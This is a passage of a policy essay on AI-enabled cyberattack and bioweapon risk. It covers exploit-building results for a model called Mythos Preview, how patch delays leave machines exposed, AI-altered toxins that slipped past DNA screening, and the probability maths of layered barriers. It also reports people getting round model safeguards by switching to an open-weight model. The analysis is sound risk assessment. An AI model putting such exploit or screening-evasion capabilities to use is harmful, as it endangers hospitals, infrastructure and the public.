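AISI recommends regular updates, strong access controls and thorough logging, because the systems that Mythos Preview can take over are the ones that lack them. These measures need constant upkeep, and even specialists miss flaws. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of their own research platform, and found a mistake in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An ordinary company probably has more such mistakes, although it could use the same models to look for them.

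Monitoring matters more against AI than the simulations suggest, because it means a failed attempt can end the attack. Suppose each attempt to break in has a 5% chance of success. Without monitoring, a model that makes 100 independent attempts gets in more than 99% of the time. Now suppose each attempt also has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. The attacker then succeeds only one time in five, however many attempts it is prepared to make. That is a large improvement for any one organisation, but an attacker who targets 30 such organisations at once would still expect to get into six.

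Computing is the closest thing to a material requirement, since somebody has to own or rent the chips, but it costs little. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' list prices, though DeepSeek's model does not get as far. Difficult targets cost more. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on the thousand runs that produced the OpenBSD bug and several dozen other findings.

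Spending more on computing also improves results. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that multiplying the computing budget by a given factor added a similar amount of progress each time, with no sign of levelling off. Cost may therefore keep a petty criminal away from a hard target, but it is unlikely to stop a state or a successful ransomware gang.

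A thief also has to turn access into money. In 2016, hackers who had broken into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank sent orders to transfer nearly $1 billion. Banks stopped or recovered most of it, but about $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. A better AI model would not have made the receiving banks less suspicious. Ransomware gangs avoid some of this problem by making victims pay in cryptocurrency, and spies who only want to read files don't have it.

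Physical damage usually requires knowledge of a particular plant. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, depended on detailed information about the equipment at one site. Models have made some progress at attacking industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulated attack on one, called "Cooling Tower", but the later version completed it in three of ten attempts. Real plants also have protections that no program can switch off, such as mechanical pressure valves, and people who can take over by hand. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored power within hours by operating switches manually.

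An attacker can still injure someone without wrecking a machine. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for London hospitals, delayed thousands of procedures. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

Most of the barriers on the list are work that each organisation has to do for itself and keep doing. A government can't protect everyone by guarding any of them at a few sites, as it can with enriched uranium. The barriers vary enormously in strength, and an attacker can look for the weakest.

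### The exposure window

The most important difference between organisations may be how quickly they install fixes. A machine is exposed from the time an attacker can exploit a flaw until the owner installs the fix. Publishing a fix is itself risky, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out where the flaw was.

Exploiting a flaw after its fix was released used to take scarce expertise, which gave system owners time to install the fix. WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

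The same team gave Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs on web pages. The model built its first working exploit in under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Firefox users typically waited 19 days for the corrected version after a fix appeared in the public source code. The model also produced eight exploits for Windows, whose source code is secret, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The Firefox tests used only the engine, not the whole browser. A real attacker would also have to find targets, reach them and avoid detection.

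In a simplified example, a software company publishes a fix on day 0. An office forces its computers to restart with the fix on day 11, the schedule Xiao and colleagues give for one of Microsoft's faster update services. A hospital scanner gets the fix at a service visit on day 90, and an old security camera never gets it because the manufacturer no longer supports the camera.

| Machine | Fix installed | At risk if an exploit takes 30 days | At risk if an exploit takes one day |
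|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer | Day 11 | Never | 10 days |
| Hospital scanner | Day 90 | 60 days | 89 days |
| Unsupported camera | Never | From day 30 onwards | From day 1 onwards |

Models also help people find more flaws. Suppose the number of serious fixes for each machine rises from four a year to 20. If we multiply the number of flaws by the days each stays open, the scanner's total rises from 240 days of risk a year to 1,780. That means about five exploitable flaws are open at any moment on average, up from fewer than one. The office's total rises from zero to 200 days. With some effort, the office can probably install fixes within two days, which would cut its total to 20. The hospital often can't update the scanner that quickly, because the manufacturer controls its software and somebody has to check that an update won't disrupt patient care.

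This example counts only from the day of the fix, which leaves out the main benefit of faster discovery. Anyone who had found the OpenBSD bug could have used it at any time in 27 years. For a machine whose owner updates it promptly, the discovery replaced a very long period of exposure with a short one. If developers work through the old flaws and start checking new code with models before releasing it, fixes should become rarer. Well-maintained machines will then end up safer than they were before AI, while the camera still has all its old flaws, which are now public knowledge.

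Xiao and colleagues expect the growing danger to fall on industrial control systems, medical devices and household gadgets. A water company, for example, can't restart its pumps whenever a fix arrives. Installing only the most urgent fixes is also risky, because Microsoft's ratings reflect how hard a flaw is for a person to exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the study as unlikely or less likely to attract an exploit, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14.

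Repair is slow even before the fix reaches the owner. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, had far more to fix. Bad reports do not seem to have been the cause, since contractors who checked 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. Aspen Digital found that repair had not sped up, which suggests that the backlog continued.

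### The argument that restriction disarms defenders

Joshua Saxe, a researcher in AI and computer security, thinks the usual response to AI cyber capability is backwards. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders adopt new tools faster, and that defenders are better placed to do so. There are more of them, they have far more chips, and they control the software under attack, so they can test it before release. Skilled teams can already break into almost any organisation without AI, so defenders have more to gain from it.

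Saxe adds that serious attackers avoid hosted models because the providers watch for them. They can instead take open-weight models, remove the safety training and fine-tune them for hacking. Tight restrictions on hosted models would therefore mainly hinder defenders. He wants providers to offer their models' full hacking ability widely, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He admits this would help some attackers, but thinks it would be worse for democracies to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers.

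After the July break-in at Hugging Face, its staff wanted AI to help them investigate. The safeguards on leading American models blocked the request, so the staff used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, Axios reports. According to CSIS, AI let them reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

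Some of Saxe's other evidence now looks weaker. He wrote on 1 July that attackers were mostly using AI to improve familiar tactics and that the predicted crisis had not arrived. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident three weeks later, and GLM-5.3 came out the following month. His point about skilled attackers also leaves out unskilled ones. If experts could already break into almost any system, a capable model mainly increases the number of people who can do the same. In June, a security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits.

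The defenders' advantage in numbers and chips is also unevenly distributed. Most of those chips belong to large technology companies, and a rural hospital can't borrow them. The hospital gets some protection when Microsoft patches Windows, but only after it installs the patch.

The history of fuzzers, the bug-finding programs that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, gives Saxe more lasting support. Carlini and colleagues, who work for the company that restricted Mythos Preview, draw the same lesson from it, though they note that fuzzers also helped attackers. They expect powerful models to eventually favour defence too, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

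The precedent of fuzzers is good evidence about where things may settle, but weaker evidence about how much damage attackers will do before then. A fuzzer finds inputs that crash a program. Turning a crash into an attack used to require an expert, and defenders employed a good share of those experts. Mythos Preview does both steps. It also finds flaws that fuzzers miss, including one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times.

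Saxe and Anthropic both want defenders to have the best tools, but they disagree about who should get them first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Mythos Preview to 11 large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In October it expanded the scheme into a three-tier programme for security professionals who pass its checks.

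That head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3's weights became available. Zhipu had set aside only two weeks for selected security partners to work with the model before it published the weights. In the example above, five months is long enough for the scanner's service visit if the fix exists at the start, but two weeks is long enough only for the office computer. Toner's adaptation buffer is useful to the extent that people fix software and install the fixes during it. Most of the partners already had strong security. Choosing them makes sense if the aim is to fix widely shared software, but it doesn't help hospitals that have no one to install the fixes.

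The US government is trying to coordinate some of this work. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary clearinghouse, and the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. AI companies would search software for flaws, software makers would write the fixes, and operators of critical infrastructure would install them. The clearinghouse is supposed to rank the flaws and stop agencies from duplicating searches. The White House said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive reports.

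Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, called the launch "light on how it actually works" and noted that the government had not named the infrastructure companies involved. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists further open questions, including how long participants would keep a flaw secret, whether anyone would have to commit to writing or installing a fix, and how fixes would reach equipment already in use. Most of the scanner's risk comes from that last step, so a clearinghouse that only speeds up discovery could leave hospitals worse off.

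### Data that would show who gains

For each serious flaw, it would be more useful to compare how long after the fix's release attackers began exploiting the flaw with how long owners took to install the fix than to count the flaws that models find. A count can't settle the argument, because whether a high one is good or bad news depends on whether owners install the fixes. The comparison would need separate figures for banks, hospitals, utilities and small firms, since an average would mostly reflect large organisations that update quickly.

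It would also help to know what share of flaws attackers were already using when defenders found them. If that share falls, defenders are increasingly finding flaws first. Searching the same software repeatedly with equally good models could show whether its old flaws are running out. If each search finds about as many as the last, the transition that Carlini and colleagues expect will be long.

Losses matter most and are the hardest to measure. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year but says the figure is difficult to estimate, so even a large change could go unnoticed. Victims often don't report attacks, and nobody sees how attackers use a downloaded model. Insurers have some of the best records of actual losses and could publish them by size and type of organisation. Governments could also run a trial that pays for AI-assisted repair at randomly chosen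 hospitals. Testers would then try to break into those hospitals and the others in the trial.

Saxe's position would be much stronger if losses at small organisations stayed level through 2027 while anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos Preview. If national losses fell but hospitals and utilities lost more, both sides could claim to be right, and the case for delaying open releases would depend on whether anyone used the delay to update hospital and utility systems.

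## Does AI weaken several barriers at once?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for defending the points where harm would occur. Their argument depends on those defences holding as models improve. Most trials test a single barrier, such as laboratory skill or the screening of DNA orders. A model that made several barriers a little easier to pass could raise the total risk far more than researchers could tell from any one of those trials.

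### Multiplying the chances

An attack succeeds only if the attacker gets past every barrier, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance of passing the first barrier, p₂ is the chance of passing the second for an attacker who has already passed the first, and so on. If each chance is 10%, the chance of passing all four barriers is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

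A model that doubles the chance of passing one barrier, from 10% to 20%, doubles the overall chance of success to 1 in 5,000. A model that doubles the chance at all four barriers multiplies the overall chance by 16 (2⁴), to 1 in 625. A trial that tested only one barrier would measure only a doubling.

AI can increase an attacker's overall chance of success most by weakening the strongest barriers. If attackers already pass a barrier half the time, AI help with that barrier can at most double their overall chance, but raising a 1% chance of passing to 10% multiplies it by ten. The overall chance also can't exceed the chance of passing the strongest barrier. If a small group has one chance in a million of obtaining enough fissile material, its chance of building a nuclear weapon is no higher than that, even if a model makes every other step certain.

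The condition that the attacker has already passed the earlier barriers is easy to overlook. Suppose one group in ten is highly capable and passes each barrier 55% of the time, while the others pass each one 5% of the time. If randomly chosen groups were tested on any single barrier, an average of 10% would pass, as before. But more than half of the groups that pass the first barrier are highly capable, so they are more likely to pass the next. The chance that a randomly chosen group passes all four is therefore about 1 in 109, rather than the 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying the four averages.

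In this example, an ordinary group has a 1 in 160,000 chance of passing all four barriers, and a capable group has about a 1 in 11 chance. A model that gave ordinary groups the abilities of capable ones would help them at every barrier.

### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers often use the beta-factor method to estimate the danger of common-cause failures, such as a power cut that stops both a pump and its backup. The American engineer Karl Fleming introduced the method for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. It divides each component's failures into independent failures and a fraction, β (beta), that comes from a cause shared with the other components.

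Applied to the four barriers, the method counts a barrier as failed when an attacker gets past it. Each barrier fails 10% of the time. If β is 10%, a shared cause defeats all four 1% of the time. Four independent failures add only 0.09⁴, or about 0.007%. The total is just over 1%, about a hundred times the original 1 in 10,000. A fifth barrier with the same weakness would hardly reduce the total, because the shared cause would defeat it too.

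Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, and nobody has such records for barriers to weapons. β is probably much lower for these barriers than for two identical pumps, since customs checks and vaccines have little in common. AI is also more likely to weaken a barrier than to remove it. The calculation is still a useful warning that even a small shared weakness can matter more than the number of barriers.

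In hacking, a single model can weaken several barriers at once because it can find a flaw, write the exploit and move through the network. In biology, Liu and colleagues gave AI agents three tasks from different steps of the process, and the code one model wrote for a robot worked in a real laboratory.

Defenders can create a shared weakness if they all adopt the same AI model. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on one base model may fail in the same way, though they have so far found little evidence of this in practice. If a DNA supplier and a contract laboratory both used the same model to check customers, a false story that got past one might well get past both.

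### The test of DNA screening software

The best-documented case of AI weakening a later barrier involves the software that checks DNA orders. In October 2025, *Science* published a study of this software led by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the team started with 72 natural proteins of concern, mostly toxins. It used freely available AI tools to design 76,080 altered versions, then sent their genetic sequences to four developers of screening software.

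DNA screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so an altered protein might go undetected and still function. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one product caught only about 23% of the altered proteins.

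After most of the developers updated their products, average detection rose to 72%. This average is not strictly comparable to the earlier figure, which describes a single product. It also includes many altered proteins that probably would not work. The updated software missed about 3% of the altered proteins that looked most dangerous.

The team did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins. Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) quotes the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, who thought laboratory work would be an important reality check but might violate treaties against biological weapons.

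The risk depends heavily on whether the altered proteins still work. Suppose the screening software misses 5% of original toxins and 77% of altered ones, but only one altered toxin in 20 still works. An attacker who orders the original has a 5% chance of getting a working toxin past the check. With an altered version, the chance is 0.77 × 0.05, or just under 4%. Altering the toxin makes the screening barrier much weaker but adds another barrier, the chance that the protein no longer works, which in this example slightly more than cancels the attacker's gain.

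Later evidence is fairly reassuring about present tools. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite a laboratory study that used harmless proteins as stand-ins and suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the updated software. The team also tested whether the four software products could still recognise altered proteins from short pieces of their genetic sequence. Two did this well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many threats and one raised too many false alarms, but both improved after upgrades.

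Wittmann and colleagues also warn that this kind of software will fail if design tools become able to make functional proteins that barely resemble natural ones. A replacement would have to predict what a protein does, and none is ready for use. Their work is mainly about toxins, which do not spread from person to person, so it provides less evidence about pandemic risk.

### Impersonation, theft and automated laboratories

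AI might also help an attacker pass a DNA supplier's customer checks. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, these include checking whether the stated purpose of an order is plausible. A language model can write a convincing research plan, and other AI tools can imitate a face or a voice. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. There is no public case of anyone using such impersonation to buy dangerous DNA.

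Better impersonation may also be unnecessary at present. The University of Nebraska's medical centre carried a report on a 2024 test in which MIT researchers ordered and received all the genetic material needed to recreate a past pandemic virus. Better impersonation can add little to the risk while suppliers let such orders through, but it will matter more once the new American rules make customer checks stricter.

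Hackers could also attack the organisations that guard materials. Between 2011 and 2013, drug traffickers used hackers to break into computer systems at the port of Antwerp, which let them find and collect containers with cocaine hidden inside before the owners arrived. They did this without AI, and today's models would make such a break-in easier. There is no public evidence that anyone has used an AI-assisted attack to obtain weapons material. A false database entry might delay discovery of a uranium theft, but the thief would still have to carry the metal past guards. DNA suppliers are probably more exposed, because they take orders online and post small parcels to strangers.

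Automated laboratories could weaken the skill barrier. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics*, describe systems in which AI proposes a protein, an experiment tests it and the AI uses the result to make its next proposal. Legitimate researchers already use such systems to speed up their work. It remains conjecture that an untrained person could use one to make a weapon, because someone still has to supply the machines, prepare the samples and fix problems.

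A novice who could not afford robots might pay an automated laboratory to do the work. Success would then depend less on the novice's skill and more on getting past the laboratory's customer check. The DNA supplier relies on the same kind of check, so one convincing false identity might get past both.

| Barrier | What people have demonstrated | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA sequences | AI-altered proteins escaped the older software in computer tests | A working toxin that escapes the updated software |
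| Checks on customers | Fraudsters have used AI to impersonate company staff | An attacker using AI impersonation to buy dangerous DNA |
| Guarding of materials | Models have broken into company networks; smugglers hacked a port without AI | An AI-assisted theft of weapons material |
| Laboratory skill | AI-written code ran a robot that assembled DNA | A novice making a weapon in an automated laboratory |

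The evidence so far shows AI temporarily weakening one barrier and giving attackers plausible ways to weaken others. Nobody has shown it helping a single attacker get past a whole series of barriers to a biological weapon.

### AI on the defenders' side

The Wittmann study is also good evidence that defenders can use AI to strengthen a barrier. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked quietly with other organisations for ten months to develop a fix, which DNA suppliers around the world then received. The researchers found the weakness before any known attacker used it. They withheld the most sensitive data, and a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, now decides who may see it.

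Defenders can benefit from this multiplication as much as attackers. If AI halved the chance of passing each of the four barriers, the chance of passing all four would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 160,000. If it doubled the chance at two barriers and halved it at the other two, the overall chance would stay the same. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that people should pay at least as much attention to AI's uses in biosecurity as to its threats.

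*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that repairing the weaknesses in screening will probably require the same AI technology that threatens it. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts whether a protein would be harmful, beginning with toxins because they are the easiest case. Only a small share of the vast number of possible proteins could work, so a model may be able to learn what the dangerous ones have in common.

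NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a different approach, Google DeepMind's prototype SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without stopping them from working. A supplier could use the mark to learn where a design came from, but an attacker could choose a design tool that doesn't add it. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

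Attackers and defenders each have an advantage. An attacker can use one downloaded model against every barrier, whereas defenders have to persuade separate organisations to adopt separate improvements. The screening fix does nothing at a company that does not screen. But an attacker has to pass every barrier, so defenders can concentrate on barriers that are hard for AI to weaken. Gigi Gronvall, for example, wants more investment in vaccines and hospital preparedness, according to 王. Hospital beds and stocks of masks would still help even if an attacker had used AI to deceive every supplier. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities agreed in Singapore, made this kind of resilience a separate priority because efforts to prevent harm had proved insufficient.

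### Measuring the net effect

Most existing trials give AI to the people playing attackers and leave the defences unchanged. This measures what attackers gain, but not the net effect. A better trial would compare all four combinations of attackers and defenders with and without current AI. The net effect is the difference between the result when both sides have AI and the result when neither does. Researchers would need to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials and repeat the trial as models improve.

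They would also need to test barriers in sequence with the same teams. Nobody could run enough trials to measure a chance of 1 in 10,000, but testing two barriers would be manageable. If teams pass each barrier 10% of the time and the barriers are independent, about 3 teams in 300 should pass both. In the earlier example, where one group in ten is highly capable, about 10 in 300 would pass both. If AI increased the number passing both by more than expected from the separate pass rates, the model would be a shared cause.

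Undercover test orders placed with DNA suppliers could provide part of this data. Monrad and colleagues want attackers to remain unsure which suppliers would let an order through, so testers should publish the overall pass rate and tell each company its own result privately.

The speed of repair matters too. Ten months was fast enough in 2024, since no attacker is known to have used the weakness, but design tools may improve more quickly in future. Regulators could record how long each fix takes to develop and what share of suppliers have installed it.

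Real attacks are so rare that they will provide little evidence about any of this. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, said in 2025 that the company had referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years. He found this comforting and thought the number of people seriously attempting misuse might be close to zero. But the figure includes only orders the company noticed, and it comes from years when few people had the skill to use what they bought. If AI makes success look more likely, more people may try. Five times as many attempts, each 16 times as likely to succeed, would mean 80 times as many expected successes.

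## Do catastrophic stakes justify a barrier in the model as well?

If one successful attack could kill millions of people, a barrier in the model may be worth building even if it fails half the time and DNA screening, police work and vaccines are also in place. Developers might build such a barrier by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse or keeping the weights private. Because this barrier would supplement the later ones, people can accept the argument for it and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that most defences belong outside the model.

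### The expected toll

The argument uses an expected loss, which is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how severe a success is. Multiplying the three gives the toll:

Expected deaths a year = attempts a year × chance that each succeeds × deaths per success

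Suppose, for illustration, that people make 100 attempts a year at a biological attack, each with a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding and killing 10 million people. The expected toll is 100 × 0.000001 × 10,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. A barrier in the model that stops half the attempts would prevent 500 of those deaths.

An attack would succeed about once in 10,000 years, so in nearly every year nobody would die and the barrier would seem to have done nothing.

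| Change to the example | Expected deaths a year without the barrier | Deaths the barrier prevents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10 attempts a year | 100 | 50 |
| 1 million deaths per success | 100 | 50 |
| Chance of success 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of success 1 in 100 million | 10 | 5 |
| Barrier stops 10% of attempts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Barrier stops 90% of attempts | 1,000 | 900 |

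The chance of success matters most because it is the hardest to estimate. Nobody can confidently rule out either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million, and the expected death toll is 10,000 times higher at the first figure than at the second. The quality of the barrier matters much less, because improving it from 50% to 90% multiplies the expected number of lives saved by only 1.8.

Ryan Greenblatt estimates that open models that help amateurs would cause 100,000 deaths a year, a hundred times the toll in this example. He reasons in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1%. Those two figures multiply to only about 30,000 deaths a year, so most of his total evidently comes from higher probabilities or deadlier pandemics. He guesses that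 filtering or unlearning might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, which by his figures would save at least 50,000 lives a year.

He also thinks that much better DNA screening could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. That would make an additional barrier in the model less valuable. If screening cut the expected death toll in the example from 1,000 to 100, a barrier that stopped half the remaining attempts would save only 50 lives.

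A barrier may also stop mainly the attackers who are least likely to succeed. Suppose 90 of the 100 attackers are amateurs, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of success, and the other ten are experts who account for the rest of the danger. A barrier that stops 50 amateurs and no experts halves the number of attempts but saves only 50 lives a year on average.

### The price in legitimate work

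Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so 500 lives a year are worth $500 million to $5 billion. If the barrier made 200,000 researchers each lose five hours a year, at $100 an hour, it would cost $100 million a year and be well worth having.

Lost discoveries could do much more harm than lost hours. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. If a restriction caused a three-day delay in a treatment that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 500 more people would die, as many as the barrier saves in a year. The harm a barrier does therefore depends mainly on whether it blocks a narrow set of facts about weapons or a large part of biology.

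Phishing gives a very different result. Suppose criminals send a large company a million phishing emails a year, one in 1,000 works, and each success costs the company $2,000, for a total loss of $2 million a year. A mail filter that stops 99% of the emails cuts the loss to $20,000. Adding a barrier in the model could then save at most $20,000 a year, and it would have to block many ordinary emails to do so. The company also sees its losses as they happen, so it can adjust the filter and insure itself, whereas a society that waited for a pandemic to reveal a weak barrier would learn of it only after millions of deaths.

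### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others should limit the harm. It is standard practice in aviation, computer security and nuclear power. In a typical nuclear plant, ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material. The pellets are sealed in metal tubes inside a steel vessel, which is itself inside a containment building. The plant also has emergency cooling, and local authorities have evacuation plans. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the reactor core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

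Nuclear regulators expect these layers to be as independent as possible, to avoid common-cause failures, but they don't expect any one layer to be perfect. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the backup generators.

If one skilled person restores the knowledge filtered out of an open-weight model and posts the altered model online, anyone who finds that copy can avoid the filter. Restoring the knowledge may take little further training. A crack in one reactor's containment building, by contrast, leaves every other reactor's containment intact. A filter that stops half of all attackers in its first month might therefore stop very few a year later. The provider of a hosted model can repair its safeguards, so a benefit that continues year after year is more plausible there.

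### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Insurers use past cases to price car insurance. Astronomers combine theory with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one. They argue that there are no comparable cases and no such theory for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasts of it are guesses.

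These guesses vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting specialists put it close to zero. A good track record doesn't show whose guess to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true odds of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

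They object to using such numbers to limit people's freedom, for example by restricting open models. They think a government that imposes a burdensome policy owes the public a justification that reasonable people could not simply reject.

Biological attacks have more precedent than extinction. Past pandemics give some idea of how many people might die, and police and court records give some idea of how often people try. The objection applies most strongly to the estimated chance of success, which affects the result most. Even ten years with 100 attempts a year and no successes would show only that the chance per attempt is probably below 3 in 1,000. That limit is 3,000 times the figure in the example, so a long period without a successful attack is little help in choosing between estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million.

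The JASON panel, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about terrorism. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the panel as saying that nobody can validate models of rare events that have not occurred. The panel nevertheless suggested that rare events might follow the same pattern as smaller, more frequent ones. On that assumption, it put the chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 at about 7% in ten years, though it gave reasons for caution.

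Insurance offers another way to get better numbers. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that the US government already makes insurers estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a dirty bomb in Atlanta. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios of AI disasters and that independent underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. They expect this to calm some fears and raise others, since a vague disaster can seem less likely once somebody has to spell out every step. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), Carpenter calls on the federal government to run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks.

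In the existing exercise, insurers estimate what an attack would cost if it happened. Underwriters have plenty of data on property and medical bills, so they could probably improve the severity estimate, but they have no better record of successful engineered pandemics than anyone else.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stating beliefs as probabilities because others can then check who tends to be right. This works for fairly frequent events, but the example of the two forecasters shows how hard it is to check estimates of very rare ones.

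### Large imagined losses

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn of a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. If a success in the example killed all 8 billion people instead of 10 million, the expected deaths would rise from 1,000 to 800,000 a year. Counting everyone who might ever be born could make the number as large as one liked, and almost any restriction would then seem worthwhile.

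The chance of success has to fall as the imagined number of deaths rises, because killing everyone is much harder than killing 10 million people. Nobody knows by how much, but an analyst who keeps the chance fixed has already assumed an answer to whether the stakes justify a barrier.

Hypothetical losses can also be used to argue against restriction. A model might have helped design a vaccine that would have stopped an even worse natural pandemic if it had not been restricted. Both scenarios need evidence for each step, such as trials of how much the model helps attackers or records of how much it speeds up vaccine research, so that the decision doesn't depend on which scenario is more frightening.

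### Precaution without precise probabilities

A government that refuses to use a probability still has to decide whether to restrict models. If it leaves them unrestricted because nobody knows the risk, it is acting as though the risk is small enough to accept.

One rule for such cases is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It can be applied without probabilities, but it gives no clear advice when one option could end in a pandemic started by a terrorist and the other in a natural pandemic.

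A break-even calculation of how likely an attack would have to be for a restriction to be worth its cost is more useful. Suppose, again for illustration, that a successful attack kills 10 million people, society values each life at $5 million, and the restriction halves the chance of an attack.

| Cost of the restriction a year | Yearly chance of an attack at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| $25 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
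| $1 billion | 1 in 25,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 250 |

People with very different estimates of the risk can still agree on some rows of the table. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 and someone who thinks it is 1 in 500,000 should both accept the cheapest restriction and reject the most expensive, and disagree only about the middle one. A narrow filter on weapons-related biology might belong near the top of the table, and a ban on all capable open-weight models near the bottom.

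This approach is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Unlike cleaner indoor air, a filter would not meet the second condition, because it has no benefit if nobody attempts an attack.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help in judging whether a given action would change that chance. It argues that an attack like that of 11 September 2001 deserves full planning even if it is unlikely, and recommends tying changes of plan to things people can observe. For example, a developer could decide in advance to filter more strictly if a laboratory trial found that its model tripled novices' success rate.

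### When another layer makes things worse

After the attacks of 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned that this could backfire. He observed that leaders have good reason to be seen doing something after a disaster, even when nobody is sure what caused it.

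Sagan describes three ways in which extra protection can reduce safety. An added guard may turn out to be a threat, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. Guards may become less watchful because each assumes that another will raise the alarm. Managers who feel safer may take greater risks. The booster joints on the space shuttle Challenger had a backup rubber seal, which made damage to the first seal seem tolerable, but both seals failed on a cold morning in 1986.

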